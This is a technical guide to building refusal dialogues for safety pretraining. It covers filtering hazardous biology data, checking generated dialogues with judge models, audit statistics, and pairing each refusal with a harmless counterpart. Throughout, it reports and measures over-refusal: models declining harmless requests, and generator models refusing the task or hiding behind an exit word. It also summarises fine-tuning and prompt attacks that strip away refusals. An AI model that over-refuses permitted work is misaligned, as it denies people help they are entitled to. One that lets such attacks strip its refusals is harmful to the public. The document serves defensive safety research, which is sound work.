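For a few subjects, even stating the aim of a request can be hazardous. A request to use [COMMON PRODUCT] to cause [SERIOUS HARM] reveals that the product can cause it, even with the steps removed. Small error rates also matter more for these subjects than for one like refund fraud, where a few missed details would do little harm. If a developer makes 10,000 dialogues about weapons of mass destruction and the checks miss a dangerous detail in one of every thousand (an invented rate), ten of those details end up in the corpus.

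The alternative is to keep such documents away from both the generator and the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a specialised list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. A milder version sent the flagged midtraining documents to a classifier, which put about half of them back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

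Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects from 43% to about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. These figures exclude questions that other models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Knowledge of other subjects didn't noticeably suffer. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the post-training defences compared with them could withstand.

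These results seem to conflict with the argument for RefuseWeb, since Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe documents made their models less safe. O'Brien and colleagues think the difference is between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, so a developer can remove it. A propensity, such as writing insults or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. To test this, they attacked a filtered model from the *Safety Pretraining* work. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered version, and more vulnerable to one type of prompt attack. This fits their explanation, but the models had just 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

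This distinction is a good guide to which documents to convert. Anybody can understand the headphones post, and a model that had never read it could still write a false complaint. Leaving out such posts would do little, so the model needs to learn to refuse. A technical paper on making [PATHOGEN] more dangerous contains knowledge worth leaving out, because a model would struggle to work it out for itself.

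Leaving out the hazardous detail doesn't remove the need for refusals. The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as happens when a chatbot searches the web. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful examples, prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage.

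Filtering whole documents may also make refusals harder to teach. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, the model trained without medical documents learned to refuse ordinary instructions almost as often as medical questions. The models trained with individual tokens masked or replaced didn't have this problem, although finding the right tokens requires a more precise classifier.

A developer who leaves a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data should still include some refusals about it, but shouldn't base them on the dangerous documents. A person can write the requests in everyday language, for example "Help me make a germ that spreads faster", which contains only what a newspaper reader already knows.

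The vocabulary of these dialogues may matter even if they contain no correct instructions. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers so that the advanced content was false, and added the results to midtraining. They hoped this would confuse the model being trained, but it often raised that model's scores on tests of the dangerous subjects. They suspect that biological language alone helped the model guess the answers. If so, the effect is partly an artefact of the tests, but it is still a good reason to keep technical terms out of the refusals. The vocabulary filter used on the corpus can check for these terms if it is run again on the generated dialogues.

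## Checking the dialogues before training

The exit words UNSUITABLE and HARMLESS stop some bad dialogues during generation. The developer has to find the rest afterwards, in a set that is probably far too large for anyone to read.

### Six checks

Besides testing for residual hazard, a developer can run these checks in order (all the examples are invented):

| Check | Defect it catches | Example |
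|---|---|---|
| The output parses as a dialogue | Missing or extra text | "Here is the dialogue you asked for", then a request and no reply |
| The generator did the task | A refusal to write the dialogue | A user's turn that reads "I'm sorry, but I can't write a harmful request" |
| The request is harmful | A false alarm from the scorers | "My headphones never arrived. Ask the shop for a refund", which the assistant declines |
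| The assistant declines fully | A refusal that helps anyway | "I can't help you lie to the shop, though these claims work best if you [DETAIL]" |
| The reason fits the request | A stock or mistaken reason | A refusal to write about an empty box because "sharing personal data is wrong" |
| The dialogue differs from the others | Near-duplicates and stock phrases | 4,000 requests about empty boxes, with replies that all open with "Lying to a shop" |

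A program can parse the output and check for repetition, while a judge model handles the other four checks. The repetition check comes last so that the one dialogue the program keeps from each group of near-duplicates has already passed all the others.

Maini and colleagues report none of these checks for RefuseWeb. They write that the assistant's replies "adhere strictly" to the guidelines in the prompt, but they don't say how many replies they read or how many failed. The manual review they describe covered the rephrased documents. They may have checked the dialogues without mentioning it.

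Parsing should cause little trouble with a recent generator. When Minder and colleagues generated moral reflections for 51.4 million documents, about 15,800 (0.03%) came out empty because of parsing failures. Their pipeline retried failed documents up to three times and saved unreadable output for a better parser to process later. Retrying is fine after a formatting error, but not after an UNSUITABLE response. A developer who replaces "User" and "Assistant" with other names, as in RefuseWeb, should parse the dialogues first.

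### Generators that refuse the task

When a model refuses to write a dialogue, the failure is easy to miss because the output resembles the refusal the developer wants. Searching for "I can't help with that" won't find these failures, since every good dialogue contains something similar. If one call writes the user's turn and another writes the reply, the first model's apology can end up in the user's turn, and the second model may politely accept it.

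Nobody seems to have published how often models refuse to turn harmful pages into dialogues. The closest evidence comes from detoxification, in which a model rewrites abusive text politely while keeping its meaning. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, gave GPT-4o-mini 11,905 pieces of hate speech, and it refused to rewrite 4,103 of them, or 34%. A second prompt with more instructions got it to rewrite 474 of those. The team dropped the remaining 3,629, which left 8,276 pairs of original and rewritten text.

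Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested nine models on three English collections of abusive text. The models refused about 3% to 32% of the time, counting rewrites with unwanted moral advice as refusals. GPT-4o-mini refused only 12% of one collection, so the prompt and the choice of texts seem to matter a lot. Refusals are rarer when a text is merely controversial. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models edit or draft posts about subjects like abortion and gun control. The refusal rate was below 2% in 17 of its 18 tests and 8.9% in the other.

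Yuan and colleagues thought the texts they dropped might be meaningless or impossible to make polite. Later results suggest that dropping them also skews the data. Im and colleagues found that the refused texts were generally more toxic than average, and that the share of texts about nationality was 1.6 times as high among the refusals as in the whole collection. Religion and political ideology were overrepresented too. If a developer drops every page that the generator refuses, the dialogues may lack the most abusive requests and under-represent abuse of some groups.

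It would be better to send the refused pages to a more permissive generator. Im and colleagues instead translated the text into Chinese, detoxified it in Chinese and translated it back, which cut GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 12% to 1%. But they suspect that models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at recognising harm in it, and translating twice would make the wording of a request less precise.

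*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* used a judge model to find the refusals, and this worked better than keyword matching. The judge decided whether the output could itself be a social media post. It answered twice, and the text was removed if either answer was "refusal". For dialogues, the judge could instead decide whether a person might send the user's turn to an AI assistant to get help.

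*SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) used a trained refusal classifier and then ranked the outputs by the product of a harmlessness score and a score for similarity to the source. This product is low for refusals, which differ from the source, and for copies of the source, which are still harmful. Only the similarity score is useful for dialogues, since the request should be harmful.

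A cautious generator can also refuse less obviously by outputting the exit word UNSUITABLE. A developer should read a sample of the pages rejected this way that both scorers rated 5. If many are plainly harmful, the generator is probably using the exit word to avoid the task.

### Judging the request and the reply

When the judge decides whether a request is harmful, it should see only the request. The assistant's refusal strongly suggests that something is wrong, so a judge that sees it may label an innocent request harmful.

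To check the reply, a developer could adapt a judge prompt that Maini and colleagues wrote to test trained models on harmless requests. It sorts responses into helpful answers, irrelevant answers, partial refusals and full refusals. A partial refusal is any mixture of refusing and complying, while a reply that declines and only suggests an alternative counts as a full refusal. The developer would keep only the full refusals. Maini and colleagues' other judge prompt, which is meant to detect harmful answers, is less suitable because it excludes vague or very short instances of harm, so a refusal that ends with one useful tip could pass.

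The reason given for a refusal is harder to check, because a vague one fits almost any request. Much as in the test for grounding, the judge can read the reply and pick which of five harmful requests it answers. If all five are about fraud and the reply only says that dishonesty has consequences, the judge will have to guess. Some guesses will be right by chance, so this test is more informative about a batch of dialogues than about any single one.

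### Limiting repetition

Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write abuse. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) used Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to write toxic text for training detoxification systems, and found that the models repeated a narrow range of expressions. Systems trained only on this text did significantly worse than those trained on human-written text.

A program can find near-duplicates by comparing the embeddings of the requests only, since refusals of different requests can share much of their wording. To find stock phrases, it can count how often replies begin with the same four or five words. If, say, 30% of the replies open the same way, the developer should regenerate most of them with another version of the prompt, because deleting those dialogues would also remove good requests.

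*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes a pipeline that rewrites ordinary web pages and filters much more aggressively, keeping only the 10% of outputs that a classifier scores highest. Filtering refusals this way could make them more repetitive, because a classifier that gives higher scores to one style of reply would fill the dataset with that style.

### Calibrating the judge

A judge model's verdicts are only useful if they match what careful people would decide. Minder and colleagues document how they worked on this for their moral reflections:

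1. They sampled documents from all six safety scores and generated reflections with draft prompts.
2. Six reviewers wrote 120 reviews of 83 reflections. They rated relevance, specificity, tone and grounding in the project's constitution (its written list of values) from 1 to 5, and accepted or rejected each reflection.
3. The team revised the judge's prompt about 50 times to bring its verdicts closer to the reviewers', with an AI agent proposing changes. They rejected changes that produced the right score for the wrong reason.
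4. They froze the judge, so that scores from before and after a change to a generator's prompt would be comparable. Another agent then improved a separate prompt for each candidate generator, by studying its failures and making one targeted edit at a time.
5. Four generators wrote reflections for the same 5,000 documents, and the frozen judge compared them.
6. The winner ran on 10 million documents as a pilot before the full run.

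The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with agreement of about 80%, which implies that $p_e$ was about 56%. Kappa for the same prompt could also vary by about 0.13 between runs, so a small improvement on a single run was weak evidence that the prompt was better.

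Recognising a refusal seems to be easier than rating a reflection. Im and colleagues used a judge to detect refusals and moralising, and measured its agreement with two annotators on 200 outputs. Kappa was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.70 with the other, compared with 0.88 between the two annotators.

For refusal dialogues, the ratings should cover how harmful the request is, how complete the refusal is, how well the reason fits, and the wording. Completeness has to be pass or fail. Minder and colleagues' judge accepted a reflection if its average rating was at least 4 and no rating was 2 or lower. Under that rule, a refusal that helped a little could still pass with a 3 for completeness and 5s for everything else.

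The sample should come only from documents that scored 4 or 5. In the comparison of generators, the judge accepted 96% to 98% of each candidate's reflections on harmless documents, but 77% to 91% of those on documents that scored 4. A comparison based mostly on harmless documents would have hidden this difference.

Minder and colleagues call their agreement figures illustrative because all six reviewers were also co-authors and kept adding reviews while the guidelines and the judge's prompt were changing. To measure the judge's errors, a developer should set aside new dialogues and have people label them after the judge's prompt is final.

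### Auditing the finished set

After all the checks, people should read a random sample of what remains. Suppose they read 300 dialogues and find no defects. If the true defect rate is $\theta$, the probability of this result is $(1-\theta)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If an audit finds no defects in 300 dialogues, the upper limit on the defect rate, at 95% confidence, is still nearly 1%, or about 10,000 bad dialogues in a million. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of dialogues read, gives almost the same limit. To lower the limit to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 dialogues without finding a defect. One defect among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

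The limit is also much weaker for any one kind of dialogue. If a tenth of the sample is about fraud, those 30 dialogues can't rule out a defect rate of nearly 10% among fraud dialogues. A developer who is especially worried about one subject should sample it separately.

A judge model can read far more dialogues than people can, but its mistakes change the estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for them with a formula from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of defective dialogues it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of sound dialogues it passes. If it flags a share $f$ of the whole set, then

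$$f = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{f+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Take an invented judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, which flags 3% of a million dialogues:

$$\theta = \frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.98 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.78} \approx 1.3\%$$

The judge flagged about 10,300 of the roughly 12,800 defective dialogues. Its other 19,700 or so flags are false alarms. Dropping every flagged dialogue would leave about 2,600 defective dialogues among 970,000, or 0.26%.

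This estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the specificity were 97%, false alarms would account for every flag, so the estimate would be zero. At 99%, the estimate would be 2.5%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) describes the same problem with tests for rare diseases, and notes that testing more people doesn't remove the uncertainty. Even if people had labelled 500 sound dialogues to measure the specificity, the true defect rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 2.8%.

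Lee and colleagues label a small pilot set first, then divide the remaining labelling effort to narrow the range as much as possible. When defects are rare, nearly all of that effort should go to sound dialogues, at a ratio of about 27 to 1 in this example.

Having people read a random 300 of the flagged dialogues would take even less work. If 34% of those were defective, as the example implies, the estimate would be $0.03 \times 0.34 / 0.80$, again about 1.3%, but with a range of only 1.1% to 1.5%. This method uses a direct count of false alarms instead of the specificity. It still needs labelled defects to estimate the sensitivity, and any error in that estimate would widen the range.

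If the judge flags nothing, the correction can't help. Even if the judge catches 20% of defective dialogues, no flags among 300 dialogues is compatible with a defect rate of 5%. If its sensitivity is unknown, the result sets no limit on the defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate failed none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

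The judge had often flagged such problems, writing notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations in one set. But the gate never used the judge's scores and reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules. The judge also had only three categories, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice".

A judge of refusal dialogues should have a category for every defect, and every dialogue that fails must be removed. A developer can test this by adding a few hundred known bad dialogues before the checks and counting how many remain afterwards. The count also gives a rough estimate of the share of bad dialogues the checks catch, although planted defects may be easier to spot than the generator's own. The developer must then remove any remaining planted dialogues before training.

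## Keeping the model willing to answer harmless questions

A set of dialogues can teach a model to over-refuse even if every dialogue in it passes these checks. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, if every user in the set who mentions an empty box is lying, a model can predict the replies by refusing whenever a user mentions one. It may then refuse a customer whose box really was empty.

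### How harmless words become cues

Most of the details in a harmful request are harmless on their own. The request about the headphones mentions a shop, a message and an empty box, and only the user's admission that the headphones arrived makes it fraud. Nothing in the training data marks that admission as the reason for the refusal, so the model can learn to predict a refusal from any part of the request that regularly comes before one.

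*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless parts of harmful requests. One of its examples is a request for help with a video in which actors pose as real customers. A model trained to refuse it may also start refusing harmless requests that contain "create a video", or even "Can you help me".

To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then make the request harmless with as few changes as possible. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer its own rewrite, they tried again. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each less like the original than the one before. The final version only asked how to obtain documents safely from an office.

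Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything. They trained it either on refusals alone, or on refusals with a weight of 0.2 and harmless examples with a weight of 0.8. These are the shares of harmless requests it refused:

| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals alone | Refusals weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest rewrite | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Same content in other words | 3% | 100% | 71% |
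| One element dropped | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Several elements dropped | 2% | 96% | 45% |

A model that trains only on refusals will refuse nearly everything, so the last column is more informative. Rewording the request made almost no difference, but removing parts of its content did. The model therefore seems to react to the things and events in a request as well as to particular words, like "money" in Kim and Kim's experiment. In a similar test on Llama 2, the ordinary requests that the model refused produced internal activity closer to that of the triggers than the ones it answered did.

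The effect should be weaker in pretraining, where most mentions of parcels and refunds come from ordinary web pages. But those pages seldom show a user asking an assistant for something. If most such exchanges in the corpus end in a refusal, the format itself can trigger refusals. The SafeLM recipe may have avoided some of this by accident, because two of its seven rephrasing styles are conversations, one between a parent and a child and one between two friends, in which the speakers discuss sensitive subjects without refusing.

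### Tests on models trained with RefuseWeb

Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 requests from PHTest, an automatically generated collection of requests that look harmful but aren't. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into the four categories described earlier, and both partial and full refusals count as over-refusal. GPT-4o-mini's prompt includes an example of a partial refusal in which the model calls killing time at the airport unsafe, then suggests ways to pass the time.

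The model with safety pretraining gave more helpful answers than the one with standard pretraining, and the results section concludes that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness or increase over-refusal. The introduction to the same paper, however, mentions modest over-refusal. The abstract of the NeurIPS version reports no loss of performance on "general tasks", but in the April version these are tests such as trivia and school mathematics, which provide little evidence of whether the model over-refuses borderline requests.

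In their experiment on when to introduce the safety data, Sam and colleagues used the same judge on requests from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. With ordinary sampling, models that received the data early complied slightly more often than models that received it late or never. The researchers think this is because models learn more efficiently from the high-quality synthetic text.

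With SafeBeam, the search procedure that avoids the harmfulness marker, early introduction led to slightly more refusals, but the remaining answers were more helpful. For these tests, the judge had a fifth category, "shortcircuit", for responses that stopped because the model produced the marker. A developer could replace these responses with a stock refusal, so users would see them as refusals too.

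These results are reassuring about the recipe as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about the refusal dialogues, because neither test compares models with and without the dialogues while keeping everything else the same. Post-training could also have hidden a problem. In both papers, it included WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildJailbreak contains training data against over-refusal as well as safety data. If the dialogues did make the base model refuse too much, this data may have corrected much of the problem, which might persist under different post-training.

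The tests also differ in what they can detect. Most Alpaca requests don't look harmful, so a model would have to refuse very broadly to do badly on them. PHTest is more demanding, but 300 requests are too few to reveal a small cost. Suppose two models each refuse about 10% of harmless requests (an invented rate), and treat their results as independent. The 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

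$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{300}} \approx 4.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

An increase from 10% to 13% could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 requests.

### A harmless counterpart for each refusal

The remedy is to write a second dialogue for each source document, in which a user makes a harmless request on the same subject and the assistant helps. For the headphones, the pair might be (both invented):

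| | Refusal dialogue | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Request | My new headphones arrived today and they're fine. Write me a message telling the shop the box was empty, so I get the money back and keep them. | My new headphones were due today, but there was nothing inside. Write me a message telling the shop the box was empty, so I get the money back. |
| Reply | Telling the shop the box was empty would be fraud, because the headphones arrived and the shop would carry the loss. I won't write that message. | "Hello, my headphones order arrived today, but the box was empty. Please could you refund me? I've kept the packaging in case you need to see it." |

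The two requests mention the same shop, headphones and refund, in mostly the same words. They differ in whether the headphones arrived, so the model has to use that fact to predict both replies.

Xue and colleagues tested this idea by using their harmless rewrites as training data, with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Both sets went alongside the same refusals:

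| Harmless training data | Ordinary requests refused | School maths problems refused | Harmless lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57% | 96% | Over 99% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better, although they were outnumbered almost 90 to one. The model still refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes. According to the paper's text, refusals were below their original level, but its figures for this model show an increase on every harmless test. A program counted the refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the percentages are approximate.

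The 96% refusal rate on school mathematics seems to result from this particular fine-tuning. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the model trained with Alpaca refused no mathematics problems, but it still refused 98% of the lookalikes.

A simple count shows why a small matched set can do more than a large ordinary one. Take a cue such as the word "refund". If it appears in $R_c$ refusals and $H_c$ helpful exchanges, the share of its appearances that lead to a refusal is

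$$\frac{R_c}{R_c + H_c}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refusals, 100 mention a refund. If the developer adds 20,000 ordinary exchanges, 20 of which mention a refund, refusals still make up 100 of the 120 exchanges with that word, or 83%. If the developer instead adds 1,000 answered harmless requests, each on the same subject as one of the refused requests, another 100 mention a refund. The share falls to 50%, and the word no longer helps the model decide whether to refuse.

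The counterpart has to stay close to the harmful request for this to work. Xue and colleagues repeated the training with rewrites that had lost one or several elements. Refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, about as high as with Alpaca. The looser rewrites made the model somewhat safer, as it answered about 4% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the close ones. A model that learns a finer distinction will probably refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

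### Where a close counterpart is a bad idea

In the headphones pair, a dishonest user can still get the message by leaving out the admission, and an assistant has no way to check what was in the box. Refusing everyone who reports an empty box would deny honest customers help, and dishonest ones could still write the message themselves.

The objection is much stronger when the answer is dangerous. A request to make [PATHOGEN] spread faster has a close counterpart in which the user claims to be a researcher, and a helpful answer would give both users the same dangerous information. For these subjects, the developer should choose a more distant question, such as "Why do some germs spread faster in winter?" An encyclopaedia-level answer is enough. The model may remain too cautious about nearby questions, but that is acceptable for a few subjects.

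Some counterparts should contain alarming words, because a model trained on text where "fraud" appears only in refusals may refuse to help victims of fraud and people trying to prevent it. For the headphones post, a shop owner could ask, "How do I reply politely to a customer I suspect of refund fraud?" The answer can suggest a neutral request for more information without explaining how shops detect false claims. For abusive source documents, the counterpart can simply reverse the message. A post telling [GROUP] they don't belong in this town can be paired with one that welcomes new families to it.

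The harmless version of the filing cabinet example includes the phrase "legally and securely", which no ordinary person would write about a filing cabinet. Developers should avoid such phrases. If many harmless counterparts contain them, the model may learn to answer requests that include the word "legally", and anyone can add that word to a harmful request.

### Writing the counterparts

The model that writes the counterpart can work from the finished harmful request, so it never needs to see the source document. This is an untested prompt for it:

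> Below is a harmful request to an AI assistant. Rewrite it as a request that an honest person might send.
>
> 1. Keep the subject, the setting and as much of the wording as you can. Change only what makes the request harmful.
> 2. Do not add words that announce good intentions, such as "legally" or "safely".
> 3. If a helpful answer would teach a reader how to cause serious harm, write NO CLOSE VERSION and stop.
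> 4. Write only the new request.

Another model then answers the new request without seeing the original. The program that joins the turns should treat both dialogues the same way, including when it replaces "User" and "Assistant" with other names. If only the refusals had names like "student" and "teacher", those names would trigger refusals.

The pages that the scorers flagged by mistake are another source of counterparts. Because they looked harmful to a classifier, questions about them may look harmful to a model too. For example, the article about robotic sunglasses can produce the question "How do I connect a light sensor to a motor?", with an answer based on the article. Requests that the refusal writer marked HARMLESS can also go to a model that answers them, once a judge has confirmed that they are harmless.

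Mistakes in the harmless counterparts are more serious than mistakes in the refusals. Pairing a harmful request with a helpful answer trains the model to do harm, while refusing a harmless request only makes the model slightly more prone to over-refusal. It would be sensible to keep a counterpart only if two different judges both consider the request and its answer harmless.

Several recent methods deliberately look for harmless requests that models refuse. Li and colleagues use four roles:

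1. A generator rewrites a seed request so that its risky side stands out more.
2. A guard, the classifier Qwen3Guard, labels the result. If the guard considers it safe, the generator tries again with something that looks more harmful.
3. If the guard calls it unsafe or controversial, a judge decides whether it is really harmful. If it is, the generator revises it using the judge's comments.
4. Once a request fools the guard but not the judge, a response writer answers the harmless part and either avoids the risky part or gives constructive guidance on it.

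The 1,200 seeds came from OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 automatically generated requests for testing over-refusal. Li and colleagues combined the resulting dialogues with 1,200 safety examples and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on them. They compared this with random samples of the same total size from three other datasets. Both TRIDENT sets contain only safety data:

| Training data (2,400 examples) | Unsafe answers, average of six tests | Harmless requests refused, average of five tests | PHTest requests refused |
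|---|---|---|---|
| Half safety, half borderline harmless | 9.7% | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 5.1% | 35.4% | 42.0% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 4.2% | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 10.2% | 33.2% | 31.1% |

The mixed set more than halved over-refusal compared with the TRIDENT samples, but roughly doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Part of that increase may come from the mixed set having half as many safety examples. A developer making refusal dialogues doesn't face quite the same trade-off, because the harmless counterparts can replace ordinary web text instead of refusals.

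Li and colleagues list two other training sets for the same purpose. EvoRefuse has 3,000 difficult requests that only seem malicious. FalseReject has 15,000 requests in 44 categories, with answers that include reasoning. Neither set starts from harmful web pages, so they can't replace matched counterparts, but they could supply alarming words that the source documents lack.

### Choosing the ratio and testing it

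One harmless counterpart per refusal is a reasonable starting ratio. Li and colleagues used equal numbers of each and found that neither type worked as well alone. They also cite a finding that using more than about 2,000 safety examples in fine-tuning increases over-refusal. That number won't apply to pretraining, but the finding is a reason not to add refusals without limit.

Matching removes the trigger even when there are fewer counterparts than refusals, while the ratio determines how ready the model is to refuse in general. Suppose the developer writes counterparts for a random half of the 1,000 refusals in the invented set. About 50 of the counterparts mention a refund, so the word leads to a refusal in 100 of 150 cases, or 67%. Refusals also make up 67% of all the dialogues, so the word still doesn't help the model predict a refusal. A model that refuses all sorts of harmless requests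 therefore needs more helpful dialogues of any kind, while one that refuses only harmless requests about refunds needs better counterparts about refunds.

To choose a ratio, a developer could train small models with 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 counterparts per refusal, using ordinary text to keep the total number of tokens the same. The number of refusals should also stay the same. The developer should first test each model before post-training, which can hide over-refusal, by giving it a request in the dialogue format and letting it continue. A second test after post-training shows how the model would respond to users.

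The test requests should also come in pairs, and the score should be the share of pairs for which the model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones would score between 75% and 80%.

Some pairs should cover subjects that are missing from the training dialogues, such as insurance fraud if the dialogues contain only shopping fraud. A model that does well on familiar pairs and badly on these has probably memorised particular situations. People should write at least some of the pairs, because a test set from the generator that produced the training dialogues would repeat its patterns. The judge should read whole responses, since a refusal that begins with its reason may contain none of the usual refusal phrases.

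The developer can set a maximum attack success rate, discard the ratios that exceed it, and choose the remaining ratio with the highest pair score. If the scores of two ratios are within the margin of error of each other, the ratio with fewer counterparts leaves more room in the corpus for other text.

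## Adding the dialogues to training and what they change

Once the set is final, a program shuffles the dialogues into the rest of the corpus, and the model trains on them as it would on any other text. Every published model that trained on RefuseWeb also trained on other kinds of safety data, so the effect of the dialogues is hard to isolate.

### The SafeLM training mix

Maini and colleagues started from the corpus used to train the SmolLM models. It combines FineWeb-Edu (the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational) with programming questions from StackOverflow, mathematical text from FineMath, and machine-written textbooks and stories from Cosmopedia. They kept SmolLM2's learning rate schedule, batch size and sequence length. Sam and colleagues, who reused the datasets, trained each of their models on 600 billion tokens.

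The safety steps act on the web text, and each document's safety score decides its treatment. The rephrased text comes to over 100 billion tokens. The paper gives no size for RefuseWeb, which is probably far smaller. Suppose severe documents hold 2% of 400 billion tokens of web text, and a dialogue is a quarter as long as its source (all invented figures):

$$400 \text{ billion} \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 2 \text{ billion tokens}$$

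That would be a third of 1% of a 600-billion-token run. Such a small share can still matter. The moral reflections that Minder and colleagues inserted into their corpus noticeably changed the models' behaviour, though they made up only 0.55% of the training tokens.

According to Sam and colleagues, the severe documents also came from FineWeb-Edu. If so, the generator probably received fewer posts like the one about headphones and more histories of crimes than it would have from FineWeb as a whole.

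All the models then went through the same post-training, which combined 200,000 general conversations from UltraChat with safety examples from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Refusals made up about a tenth of the post-training data. Even the model with ordinary pretraining had therefore learned to refuse before the main tests, so the comparison measures what safety data in pretraining adds to the effect of post-training.

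### New names for the speakers

In RefuseWeb, names replace the labels "User" and "Assistant", so the headphones dialogue might become a request from Marta and a refusal from a librarian (both invented). The program swaps the labels as it cuts the text into tokens, so the stored dialogues can keep the original ones.

Maini and colleagues varied the speakers in the dialogues for diversity and realism. This could also stop the model from connecting refusal with a single label. If every refusal in the corpus came from a speaker called "Assistant", the model might be less likely to refuse when a company deploys it under another name, such as "Max". The disadvantage is that the model also learns that librarians and students decline harmful requests in the style of a chatbot, which could make characters in its crime fiction less realistic.

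Nobody has published a comparison of models trained with and without the swap. The closest evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who put a special marker before each reflection in pretraining. They post-trained some models with the same marker before the assistant's answers and others with the usual chat format. Matching the marker made little difference, while matching the style of the post-training answers to the reflections strongly affected how the models handled moral dilemmas. But when they changed the marker at test time, every model lost its resistance to jailbreaks.

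So the label in pretraining may not matter much, as long as the deployed model keeps the label from post-training. A sensible mix is varied names in most dialogues and the future chat format in the rest. The program that swaps the labels should change only those in front of the turns, because a refusal may contain the word "user" in an ordinary sentence. The generator for the moral education articles expects a dialogue between User and Assistant, so it should run before the swap.

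### Adding one kind of data at a time

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models, each with one more kind of data than the last, to see how much each kind contributed. After post-training, they fine-tuned every model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answered with harmful content. The requests came from four established test sets, and a classifier judged the answers.

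| Pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | – | – |
| Only documents that score 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | +13% |
| Plus rephrased documents (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 | −23% |
| Plus refusal dialogues (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | −8.5 | −25% |
| Plus moral education data | 20.0% | −5.1 | −20% |

The model trained on only the safest documents did worse than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues think it hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because its training data contained none. Adding each kind of safety text then lowered the rate.

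In the paper's own figures, moral education gave the smallest of the three reductions, although the paper describes it as bringing the largest gain. It produced the lowest rate because it was added last. The refusal dialogues gave the largest relative reduction, by a narrow margin. Since the moral education articles are derived from the refusal dialogues, one could also credit the conversion of severe documents with both reductions, which total 13.6 points.

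The advantage was much harder to see before the fine-tuning. The paper describes the rates at that point as near zero for all models, but it also says that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's rate, which would put its starting point at roughly 10%. Either way, fine-tuning on school mathematics undid much of what the ordinary model had learned about refusing, as we would expect if the case for pretraining refusals is right.

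The researchers also tested the base models before post-training by giving them the beginning of a harmful text to continue. The ordinary model produced harmful content 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The safety-pretrained model was trained with the whole recipe, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the dialogues.

### What the 8.5 points don't isolate

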